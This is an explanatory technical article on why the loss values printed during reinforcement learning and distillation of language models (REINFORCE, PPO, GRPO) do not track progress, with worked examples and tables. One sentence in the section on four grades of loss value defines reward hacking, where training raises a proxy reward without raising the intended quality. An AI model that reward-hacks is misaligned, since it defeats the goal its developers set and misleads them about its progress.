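# Training with surrogate losses whose values do not measure progress

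## What a loss value normally tells you, and how a surrogate loses it

At each training step, the software runs a neural network on some data and computes a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss would change if each of the network's parameters (its adjustable weights) moved slightly. It uses the gradient to shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The software also logs the loss at every step, and engineers usually check the curve of those values first.

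The correction uses only the gradient, so adding 1,000 to a loss changes every loss value in the log but leaves every correction the same. Many training methods rely on this because software cannot directly differentiate their true objective, such as the average reward that a chatbot's answers earn or the distance between the distribution of generated images and that of real ones. Instead, the software differentiates a surrogate loss, an expression whose gradient equals or estimates the gradient of the true objective. The log records the surrogate's value as the printed loss, which can stay at zero for a whole run or rise while the model improves.

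### Three uses of an ordinary loss

Engineers use an ordinary loss curve to see progress, compare runs, decide when to stop, and notice faults. If the loss falls, especially on held-out data, which is not used in training, the model is getting better at its task. Of two runs with the same budget, engineers keep the one with the lower loss, and they end a run when the held-out curve flattens or turns upward. If the loss jumps suddenly or is no longer a number, they check for corrupt data or a learning rate (the size of each correction) that is too large.

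These uses have different requirements, and a loss can meet one while failing the others. Seeing progress requires only that a lower loss means a better model within one run. Comparing runs requires that the loss has the same scale in both. Using the loss as an alarm requires that it changes in a recognisable way when something goes wrong.

### Pretraining, where the value does measure progress

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes the loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.693 to the sum before averaging, and one that it gave 0.25 adds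 1.386. The average is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Since this stage trains the model to predict tokens, the loss directly measures progress toward that goal.

Training loss also falls predictably, along a power law, as developers scale up model size, data and computing power (Weng, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, 2026). Engineers can therefore plan a large run from the losses of small ones.

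*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) went further and proposed the same number as a yardstick for the whole industry. The November post, by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as steep. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token used to grow by about 2 percent a year and now grows by about 17 percent. These rates can be calculated only because the loss is on the same scale for every model.

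Even here the comparison needs care. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the record, raises the possibility that the figures do not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Cutting the text differently changes the average per token even if no model has become better or worse. The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) crossed model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. Because the training data varied, they could not rank the models by loss on one fixed dataset, so they used ten benchmarks, which gave noisier results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out with a deliberately silly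 example that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, though it could be extremely capable.

The larger limit is that this loss covers only one stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own curve and notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability ratings of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also has a loss curve, which looks the same in the log, but its loss is a surrogate.

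### Forward pass, backward pass and stop-gradient

Software such as PyTorch or JAX handles a loss in two passes. The forward pass computes the loss from the parameters and records every operation. The backward pass goes through that record in reverse, applying the chain rule at each operation to get the gradient. The printed loss comes from the forward pass, while the parameter update uses the gradient from the backward pass.

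A stop-gradient returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and a gradient of zero in the backward pass, so the software treats the value as a constant when it differentiates. The operation is called `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow and JAX and `detach` in PyTorch, as van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije (2021) note in *Storchastic*. They add that surrogate losses for gradient estimation require it.

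Three small expressions show what it does. Write sg for stop-gradient and let $x = 3$.

- $x \cdot x$ has the value 9 and the slope 6.
- $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$ also has the value 9, but the software returns the slope 3, because it differentiates only the first factor.
- $x - \mathrm{sg}(x)$ has the value 0 for every $x$, and the slope 1.

Gradient descent on the last expression would decrease $x$ forever while the logged loss stayed at zero. The middle expression shows that when a loss contains a stop-gradient, the update direction need not be the gradient of the loss as written. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) formalizes this point.

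### Why sampling blocks the derivative

The rest of the argument uses a small example in which a policy chooses between two actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and the policy picks the first with probability $p$. The true objective is the expected reward, $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is 1, so training should push $p$ up.

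If the software does not know the rewards in advance, it has to try the actions. It draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the first action if $u$ is below $p$. With $p = 0.5$ and $u = 0.3$, the policy takes the first action and earns 1. Raising $p$ to 0.501 with the same draw gives the same action and the same reward, so the slope is zero. This is true for almost every draw, and at the one point where the action flips, the reward jumps and has no slope. Averaging any number of these zeros gives zero, but the correct slope is 1. Changing $p$ only changes how often each action is picked, and the reward from a single draw does not reflect that frequency.

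PyTorch's *Probability distributions*, the official documentation of its sampling functions, states that gradients cannot be backpropagated directly through random samples and describes two alternatives. The first is to rewrite the sample as a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise. The loss is then minus the reward, so a lower value still means a higher reward. This works only if the sampled quantity varies continuously and the reward is differentiable. The words of an answer do not vary continuously, and a reward that comes from running a program against its tests has no useful derivative. The second method, the log-derivative estimator, handles those cases.

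### The log-derivative estimator

Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ picks action $a$, and $R(a)$ the reward. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

The first step writes the expectation as a sum in which only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The second multiplies and divides by $\pi_\theta(a)$. The third uses the fact that the gradient of a function divided by the function is the gradient of its logarithm. The result is again an average over actions sampled from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling actions, multiplying each action's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the products.

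In the example, the first action has probability $p$ and contributes $1 \cdot 1/p$ when sampled. The second contributes nothing because its reward is 0. The average is therefore $p \cdot 1/p = 1$, as expected.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states the conditions for using this estimator, which other texts call REINFORCE or the likelihood ratio estimator. The probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters. The reward need not be continuous in the action, and its formula can be unknown because the estimator uses only its value. Where both methods apply, this estimator tends to have a higher variance than the smooth rewriting.

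### Turning the estimator into a loss

Automatic differentiation needs an expression to differentiate, so someone has to find one whose derivative is the estimator. For a single sampled action it is

$$L = -\,R(a)\, \ln \pi_\theta(a),$$

with the reward as a constant. The minus sign is there because optimisers minimise. PyTorch's documentation writes it in one line of code, the negative log-probability of the action times the reward, followed by the command that starts the backward pass.

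Schulman and colleagues generalised the trick to any computation that mixes ordinary operations with sampling steps. Each sampling step contributes a term equal to the log-probability of the value drawn times the sum of all costs downstream of that step, held fixed at their sampled values. The surrogate loss is the sum of these terms plus any costs that the parameters influence without a sampling step in between. Its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected total cost. A language model that writes a 500-token answer and receives one reward at the end has 500 sampling steps, all upstream of that reward, so its surrogate is minus the reward times the sum of the 500 log-probabilities.

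The theorem equates two gradients. It does not equate the values, and in general they differ.

### What the example prints

In the two-action example, the policy picks the first action with probability $p$. That action gives a printed loss of $-\ln p$ and the second gives 0, so the expected printed loss is $-p \ln p$. The table shows this expected loss for a policy that improves from top to bottom. It also shows the expected loss after adding 1 to both rewards, and after subtracting the mean reward, $p$, as a constant.

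| $p$ (true objective) | Rewards 1 and 0 | 1 added to both | Mean reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.555 | 0.198 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 | 1.027 | 0.124 |
| 0.50 | 0.347 | 1.040 | 0.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.420 | −0.198 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.066 | −0.045 |

In the first column of losses, the value rises to a peak of 0.368 near $p = 0.37$ and then falls, even though the policy improves throughout. The loss is 0.230 both when the policy finds the right action 10 percent of the time and when it finds it 73 percent of the time, so the value doesn't measure progress.

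The loss rises even though every update follows its gradient downward, because each update lowers the loss on data already drawn, while the next loss is computed on new data. Suppose an update moves $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2. On the old data, where the first action makes up a tenth of the actions, the loss drops from 0.230 to $-0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.161$. But the improved policy picks the first action twice as often, so the loss on fresh data is $-0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.322$.

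The rows show that loss values can't be compared between runs. At $p = 0.5$, three identical policies have losses of 0.347, 1.040 and 0, even though the expected gradient is the same in all three cases. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the log-derivative estimator averages to $p \cdot r_1/p - (1-p) \cdot r_2/(1-p) = r_1 - r_2$, and adding a constant to both rewards leaves this difference at 1. In general, adding a constant $b$ to every reward adds $b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)$ to the expected gradient, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.

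The constant does change the noise. At $p = 0.5$, a single sample from the first variant estimates the slope as 2 or 0, depending on the action. With 1 added, the estimates are 4 and −2. With the mean subtracted, both actions give exactly 1, the true slope, so the best of the three estimators at this point in the table is the one whose printed loss is zero. Schulman and colleagues recommend the mean as a baseline, a quantity subtracted from the reward, to reduce this noise. The difference between a sample's reward and its baseline is called the advantage.

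The gap between the first two loss columns is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are and is near zero when the policy always gives the same answer. For two actions, entropy is $-p \ln p - (1-p) \ln(1-p)$, which is exactly what adding 1 to both rewards adds to the printed loss. The second column therefore largely reflects entropy.

The last use of a loss value is as a warning that something is wrong. Collapse is a lasting loss of performance during training, with or without warning in the logs. In the first column, as $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss drops from 0.230 to 0.046, which would normally indicate a large improvement, but the policy has nearly stopped taking the only action that earns a reward. Van Krieken and colleagues also remark that programmers often implement surrogates of this kind incorrectly, which can bias the gradient. Because the loss has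 no expected level, its value gives them little chance of noticing the mistake.

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page of annotated code for students of reinforcement learning, says, "The loss function means nothing." It explains that the value does not approximate expected reward, even on average, and that the gradient is linked to performance only at the current parameters, with data from the current policy, so the link is gone after one step. It adds that driving the loss on a fixed batch towards minus infinity will usually make performance collapse. This can happen in the example if we subtract 2 from both rewards, so that they become −1 and −2, and a small batch happens to contain only the first action. The loss on that batch is $\ln p$, and minimising it sends $p$ to zero, which is the worst policy available.

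The warning is slightly too strong in one case. Schulman and colleagues show that if all rewards are positive and the parameters affect them only through sampling, the surrogate, averaged over all possible samples, is an upper bound on the expected cost, up to a constant. Lowering the surrogate then improves the policy, even over many steps on the old data. But practitioners nearly always subtract a baseline, which makes some of the rewards negative, so the guarantee no longer holds. Beyond this case, about all that remains of the three uses is that a loss that overflows or turns into "not a number" is still worth investigating.

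### Four grades of loss value

Surrogates differ in how much of the value they lose, and it helps to sort them into grades before looking at particular methods.

In the best case, the loss value is correct, meaning that on average it equals the true objective, perhaps with the sign reversed. Pretraining loss is correct in this sense if the objective is prediction, and programmers can also build surrogates that keep the value correct for sampled rewards. The true objective here is the one someone wrote down. In reinforcement learning, that is a proxy reward, which is used in training to stand for the intended quality. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward by means that do not raise that quality, and a correct loss value would still reflect the hacked reward.

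The second grade is a value that is correct up to an unknown constant. Pretraining loss is in this grade if the question is how far the model still is from perfect prediction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the model to the data plus the entropy of the data, and nobody knows the entropy of human text. Larsen and colleagues list this unknown floor among the known difficulties of using pretraining loss as a limit. A drop of 0.1 in the loss means a drop of 0.1 in KL divergence, but the loss doesn't show how much divergence is left. The constant can change if the data or the tokenizer changes.

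In the third grade, the value measures something else. The two-action surrogate is the standard case, since its value, $-p \ln p$, is neither the expected reward nor the expected reward plus a constant. The situation is also common outside reinforcement learning. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on training one language model to imitate another, proves that its surrogate has the right gradient at the parameters that generated the samples, but notes that this is "not equality of loss values". The same paper compares the logarithmic surrogate with one that uses the importance ratio, the probability of a sample under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. At the sampling parameters, the two have identical gradients, but the ratio is 1 for every token, while the log-probability of a token that had probability 0.5 is −0.693.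 The two losses can therefore have quite different values for the same update.

In the last grade, there is no underlying objective. A stop-gradient can produce update directions that are not the gradient of any function, including the printed loss. Such a method may still train an excellent model, but it has no objective whose value could be printed instead.

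## What the policy loss shows during reinforcement learning

The two-action policy had a single surrogate loss, but reinforcement learning of language models uses several. The three best known, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, give different loss values for the same answers from the same model.

Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If two answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25.

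### REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the log-derivative estimator turned into a loss. For $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_i$, and with the mean reward $\bar r$ as the baseline, the loss is

$$L_{\text{REINFORCE}} = -\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\, \ln \pi_\theta(o_i).$$

The factors $r_i - \bar r$ sum to zero, so this expression equals minus the covariance between reward and log-probability. The printed loss is negative when the model gives correct answers higher probability than wrong ones, and positive in the opposite case.

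The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so it depends mostly on the answer's length. Suppose the average token has a log-probability of −0.5, correct answers have 100 tokens and wrong ones have 200. The log-probabilities are then −50 and −100, and the printed loss is −9.4. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is +9.4, although the model solves the problem equally often in both cases. Without the baseline, the two losses would be +12.5 and +25.

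### PPO

Sampling answers is often the slowest part of training, so engineers like to make several updates on each batch. After the first update, however, the answers no longer come from the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho_i$, and it limits how much a change in that ratio can gain. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, give the objective that PPO maximises, and the loss is the same expression with a minus sign:

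$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big).$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint, where $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the value network, which learns to predict the reward. A common variant then rescales the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

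At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the printed loss is minus the mean advantage, which is 0 after rescaling. At later updates the ratios have changed, and as long as none reaches the clipping range, the loss is minus the covariance between ratio and advantage. It then measures how far the policy has shifted, since producing this batch, towards the actions that did better than expected. The updated policy produces the next batch, so all ratios are 1 again and the loss returns to 0.

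### GRPO on the eight answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value network and compares each answer with the others to the same problem. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \cdot 0.75} = 0.433$, so a correct answer has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.732$ and a wrong one has $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.577$. (Code that divides by $n-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.620 and −0.540. The sum over the group is zero either way.)

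Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents the method as implemented in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. By default, TRL samples eight answers per problem and makes one update per batch. The policy in training is then the same one that produced the answers, so the loss divides each token's probability by a stop-gradient copy of itself. This quotient is 1 in the forward pass, while its derivative is the gradient of the log-probability. The printed loss before the update is

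$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\,(2 \cdot 1.732 - 6 \cdot 0.577) = 0.$$

The printed policy loss is 0 whether a model solves one problem in eight or seven in eight. It is also 0 for a group in which all answers get the same reward, although the model can't learn anything from such a group. A chapter on GRPO from the publisher Manning describes the mean advantage as mostly a sanity check, because it should stay near zero by design. The loss here is that mean with its sign reversed.

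Now suppose that the software makes a second update on the same batch, and that the first one has moved the ratios to 1.1 for correct answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. The printed loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\,(2 \cdot 1.1 \cdot 1.732 - 6 \cdot 0.95 \cdot 0.577) = -0.065,$$

and with the next batch it goes back to 0. A run that improves for a thousand batches draws a thousand small dips of this kind.

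Clipping limits how far the loss can fall in each dip. Once a correct answer's ratio passes 1.2, or a wrong answer's falls below 0.8, further movement in the same direction no longer lowers the loss. For this group, the lowest possible value is −0.173, however much the policy improves. The loss has no upper limit. If the ratio of a single wrong answer rises to 5 while the others stay at 1, the loss is +0.289, and it keeps growing with the ratio. A large positive value is worth investigating because it means the policy has moved strongly towards answers that did worse than average.

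von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, advises engineers to watch the GRPO loss only for sudden jumps and not to interpret its trend. That fits the formula, though one of the reasons in the post does not. Von Csefalvay suggests that the loss can go up in an improving run because the ratios of good answers exceed the clipping threshold. But clipping those terms only holds the loss level and cannot push it up. A more ordinary cause is that a fresh batch has reset the ratios.

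The policy loss is noisier in large runs. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, each training round for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produces 8,192 answers, 16 per question, and splits them randomly into 16 minibatches of 512. If the split separates answers to the same question, the advantages in a minibatch no longer cancel exactly. Their mean then randomly varies by about ±0.04, so a dip of 0.065 would barely stand out. DeepSeek-R1's settings also put $\varepsilon$ at 10 instead of 0.2, which lowers the floor for the eight-answer group from −0.173 to −4.76.

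Correcting for the training-inference mismatch also produces small non-zero values. Many runs sample with separate, faster software, and the mismatch is the difference between the probabilities that this software and the training software compute for the same weights. TRL corrects for it by default, multiplying the terms of the loss by unequal factors, so they do not quite cancel.

### Averaging over tokens

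The loss has a term for each token in an answer. *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book's course on reinforcement learning for language models discusses the trade-offs between averaging these terms per answer, averaging them per token, and dividing their sum by a fixed length. This choice changes the gradient somewhat and the printed loss value completely.

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so every answer counts equally and the sum is zero. TRL's default is the loss from a later method, DAPO, which averages over all tokens together, so longer answers count for more. A third version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, which TRL recommends setting to the maximum answer length. The table gives the printed loss for the same eight answers and advantages as above, with all ratios at 1 and TRL's default maximum of 256 tokens.

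| Averaging | Correct 100 tokens, wrong 200 | Correct 200 tokens, wrong 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer (original GRPO) | 0 | 0 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | +0.247 | −0.346 |
| Fixed length of 256 (Dr. GRPO) | +0.169 | −0.169 |

In the first column, the two correct answers have 200 tokens between them and the six wrong ones have 1,200. The token average is $-(200 \cdot 1.732 - 1200 \cdot 0.577)/1400 = +0.247$. For rewards of 0 and 1 this has a general form. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the mean lengths of correct and wrong answers, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length of all of them, the printed loss is

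$$L = -\sqrt{p(1-p)}\ \frac{\ell_+ - \ell_-}{\bar\ell}.$$

The sign of the loss depends only on whether correct or wrong answers are longer, and it is the opposite of the sign REINFORCE gave for the same answers, where short correct answers produced −9.4. The success rate also affects the loss, but the loss does not move consistently in one direction as the success rate rises. With correct answers fixed at 100 tokens and wrong ones at 200, the loss is 0.247 when two of the eight answers are correct, 0.333 when four are, and 0.294 when seven are. A rise from 0.247 to 0.333 could mean that the model has doubled its success rate or that its wrong answers have become longer.

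A printed loss of 0 also doesn't rule out a length bias. The original GRPO loss always prints 0 in the table, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that it artificially lengthens answers during training, especially wrong ones. The loss divides by each answer's own length, so a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. Before the division by eight, the penalty is 0.0058 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and 0.0029 for one of 200 tokens. The paper introduced Dr. GRPO to remove this bias.

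### The KL term and the loss that is always zero

Many runs also penalise the policy for straying from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. TRL estimates the KL divergence between the two from the sampled tokens. Each token contributes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are its probabilities under the reference model and under the policy. The expression is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, contributes 0.016. The loss adds the average of these contributions times a weight $\beta$. (A correct value here does not guarantee a correct gradient.)

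At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL term is zero. If the advantages also cancel, the printed loss starts at 0 and from then on equals $\beta$ times the KL estimate. The loss rises as the policy learns, because learning moves the policy away from the reference model, but it would also rise if the policy drifted without learning.

Policy losses near zero have confused quite a few users. In May 2025, one of them opened a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, with a log in which all 48 lines showed a loss of 0.0. The gradient norm stayed between 0.066 and 0.125, and at the end the software reported an average loss of 0.0000217. The user asked why this happened and whether the model had been trained at all.

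Another forum member replied that the advantages cancel and only the KL term is left. To check this, the member multiplied the last KL value in the log, 0.000551, by the default weight of 0.04 and got 0.0000221, close to the reported average. Using the mean KL over all 48 lines, 0.000542, gives 0.0000217, which is closer still. The member did not settle why the individual lines showed 0.0, but rounding to four decimal places would explain it. A similar log from February 2025 fits this explanation, with a loss of 0.0 where the KL value is 0.0006 and a loss of 0.0001 where it is 0.0014.

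The reply also concluded from the nonzero gradient that the model was definitely being trained. A nonzero gradient shows that the parameters were changing, but the user probably hoped for improvement. One of the two rewards in the log, for correct formatting, was at or near its maximum throughout. The other averaged 0.72 over the first quarter of the log and 0.71 over the last quarter. The zero loss was harmless, but the model did not visibly improve, which could be seen only in the reward column.

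The reply suggested making more than one update per batch, such as four. The printed loss would then change, but only because the ratios would move away from 1 after the first update. TRL also has an option to move the reference model towards the policy every 512 steps. This lowers the KL term, and therefore the printed loss, without changing the policy.

Hugging Face's documentation mostly directs users to other metrics. *Training FAQ*, an older page, warns that in reinforcement learning the loss "may fluctuate while the actual performance improves", and recommends looking first at the mean reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. The current page on GRPO explains 21 logged quantities, but not the loss. TRL has also changed its defaults. It now averages the loss over all tokens and sets the KL weight to 0, since several studies found the KL term unnecessary for GRPO. With these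 defaults, users will therefore usually see a loss that depends on answer lengths, rather than a flat zero or a slowly rising KL term.

### What GRPO maximises while it prints zero

With one update per batch, no KL term and per-answer averaging, the GRPO loss is zero for every setting of the parameters. Its stop-gradients nevertheless produce a non-zero update, and it is natural to ask whether that update climbs some other function. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, found one for rewards of 0 and 1. If $\rho$ now stands for the probability that the model solves a given problem, GRPO in effect climbs

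$$F(\rho) = 2 \arcsin \sqrt{\rho}.$$

The derivation compares GRPO with a simpler method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Let $\hat\rho$ be the share of correct answers in the group. Let $\hat\nabla_+$ be the gradient of the log-probability averaged over the correct answers, and $\hat\nabla_-$ the same average over the wrong ones. Up to a constant factor, the RLOO update is $\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)(\hat\nabla_+ - \hat\nabla_-)$, and it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\rho$ itself. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}$. With many answers per problem, $\hat\rho$ is close to $\rho$, and the GRPO update approaches

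$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \rho}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ is the derivative of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{\rho}$, so by the chain rule the whole expression is the gradient of that function.

GRPO therefore does not quite maximise the average reward. It gives extra weight to problems that the model almost never or almost always solves. If training raises the success rate on one problem from 1 to 5 percent and lowers it on another from 50 to 45 percent, the average success rate falls from 25.5 to 25 percent. The sum of the two arcsine values rises from 1.77 to 1.92, so the model has improved on the objective that GRPO maximises.

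The result holds for large groups, but the effect is much weaker with groups of eight answers. The expected update is still the gradient of $\rho$ times a weight, but the weight is now the average of $\sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}$ over possible groups, divided by $\rho(1-\rho)$. For hard problems, most groups contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing to this average.

| Success rate $\rho$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$ | Weight, many answers | Weight, eight answers | Printed loss |
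|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.644 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.047 | 2.31 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.571 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0 |

With very large groups, a small gain in success rate counts five times as much on a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time as on one it solves 50 percent of the time. With groups of eight, it counts only 1.4 times as much.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also start from a chosen function and derive the advantages that maximise it. For instance, some training recipes multiply the GRPO advantages by $1-\hat\rho$ to emphasise hard problems, which maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{\rho} + \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. In the eight-answer group, this gives advantages of +1.299 and −0.433, while RLOO gives +0.857 and −0.286. Both sets of advantages sum to zero over the group, so programmers who implement GRPO, its reweighted version and RLOO with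 the same stop-gradient quotient will see a loss of 0 for all three, although each method maximises a different function.

GRPO belongs in the third grade of loss values from the previous section, where an objective exists but the printed value measures something else. For GRPO, an engineer could log the objective by computing $2\arcsin\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ for each problem and averaging. The result would still be an estimate from few answers, and every flaw in the reward would affect it.

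### Whether a lower surrogate means a better policy

Some practitioners think OpenAI overstated its case in writing that the loss means nothing. They argue that the surrogate is still an ordinary loss on data that stay fixed during an update. Similarly, minimising cross-entropy makes a classifier more accurate, even though cross-entropy does not measure accuracy. A policy update lowers the loss on the same answers, and with a suitable step size and a large enough sample it should also raise the reward.

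Those who argue this way concede that a given drop in the loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 only if every movement is accurate to within 0.001, and an update reduces its error from 0.01 to 0.005. The loss may fall, but the reward stays at 0.

For a single batch the argument is sound, and under the right conditions the drop in the loss can be converted into an estimated gain in success rate. Suppose the ratios of 1.1 and 0.95 in the eight-answer example apply to whole answers. Weighting each answer's reward by its ratio then estimates the updated policy's average reward. Multiplying the drop in the loss, 0.065, by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.433, gives an estimated gain of 0.028, so the success rate on this problem should have risen from 25 to almost 28 percent.

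In practice, the loss is a poor measure of improvement for several reasons. By default, TRL computes a ratio for each token rather than for the whole answer, and a ratio of 1.1 on each of 100 tokens makes the whole answer about 14,000 times as likely. The estimate is also too optimistic because it uses the same eight answers that determined the update. If the update only made the model more likely to repeat two particular texts, the loss would drop just as much as if the model had improved more generally. The loss also starts again from 0 with each batch, so the logged curve does not show the total gain over training.

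The argument also assumes that a step that improves the surrogate usually improves the reward. Ilyas and colleagues tested this assumption in 2018 with PPO and a related method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between successive policies instead of clipping. Their policies controlled simulated robots, including a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper.

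At several points in training, the researchers moved the policy's parameters along the update direction and along a random direction, and measured the surrogate and the true reward at each position. They used a million state-action pairs (a situation and the action taken in it) per position to measure the reward accurately. Early in training, the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, steps that raised the surrogate objective, and so lowered the loss, often reduced the true reward. When the researchers computed the surrogate from several orders of magnitude more data, it matched the true reward much better along TRPO's steps. PPO's steps still led to lower reward, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement.

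They also compared gradients. For a fixed policy, they used ten million state-action pairs to closely approximate the true gradient, then made ten estimates from smaller samples. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposed ones. With about 2,000 pairs, the usual amount at the time, agreement was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. It got worse as training went on and was worse for the humanoid than for the easier robots. Yet the policies kept improving. Evidently many weak and partly wrong steps can add up to progress, which supports the practitioners' argument over a whole run but not for any single step.

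The loss PPO prints for its value network was also misleading. It was small even on held-out data, but the network's predictions differed from the true expected reward by about 50 percent. This happened because the loss compares the network's predictions with targets built partly from its own earlier predictions. The network was still useful as a baseline despite its inaccuracy, since agents without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

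The experiments are old and small. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each and learned from 2,048 time steps per batch. DeepSeek-R1 started from a pretrained language model and used 8,192 answers per round, each up to 32,768 tokens long, so the surrogate and reward could agree considerably better or worse there.

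## What the loss shows when a language model learns from a teacher on its own text

In the reinforcement learning examples so far, each answer gets a single reward, so the reward for a wrong 500-token answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, can provide a signal at every token. In the older form of distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only assigns probabilities to it.

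The true objective here is the KL divergence between the student and the teacher, so the loss curve is often easier to read than GRPO's. But training software may log a different number, and even the exact KL divergence can fall while the student gets worse.

### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, presents the method as a small change to reinforcement learning code:

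1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the log-probability of each sampled token.
2. The teacher processes the same text in one forward pass, which gives its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
3. The software subtracts the second from the first. For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $c_t$, the log-ratio is $r_t = \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) - \ln q(y_t \mid c_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $q$ the teacher.
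4. The software uses $-r_t$ as the token's advantage, holds it constant with a stop-gradient, and makes an ordinary policy update.

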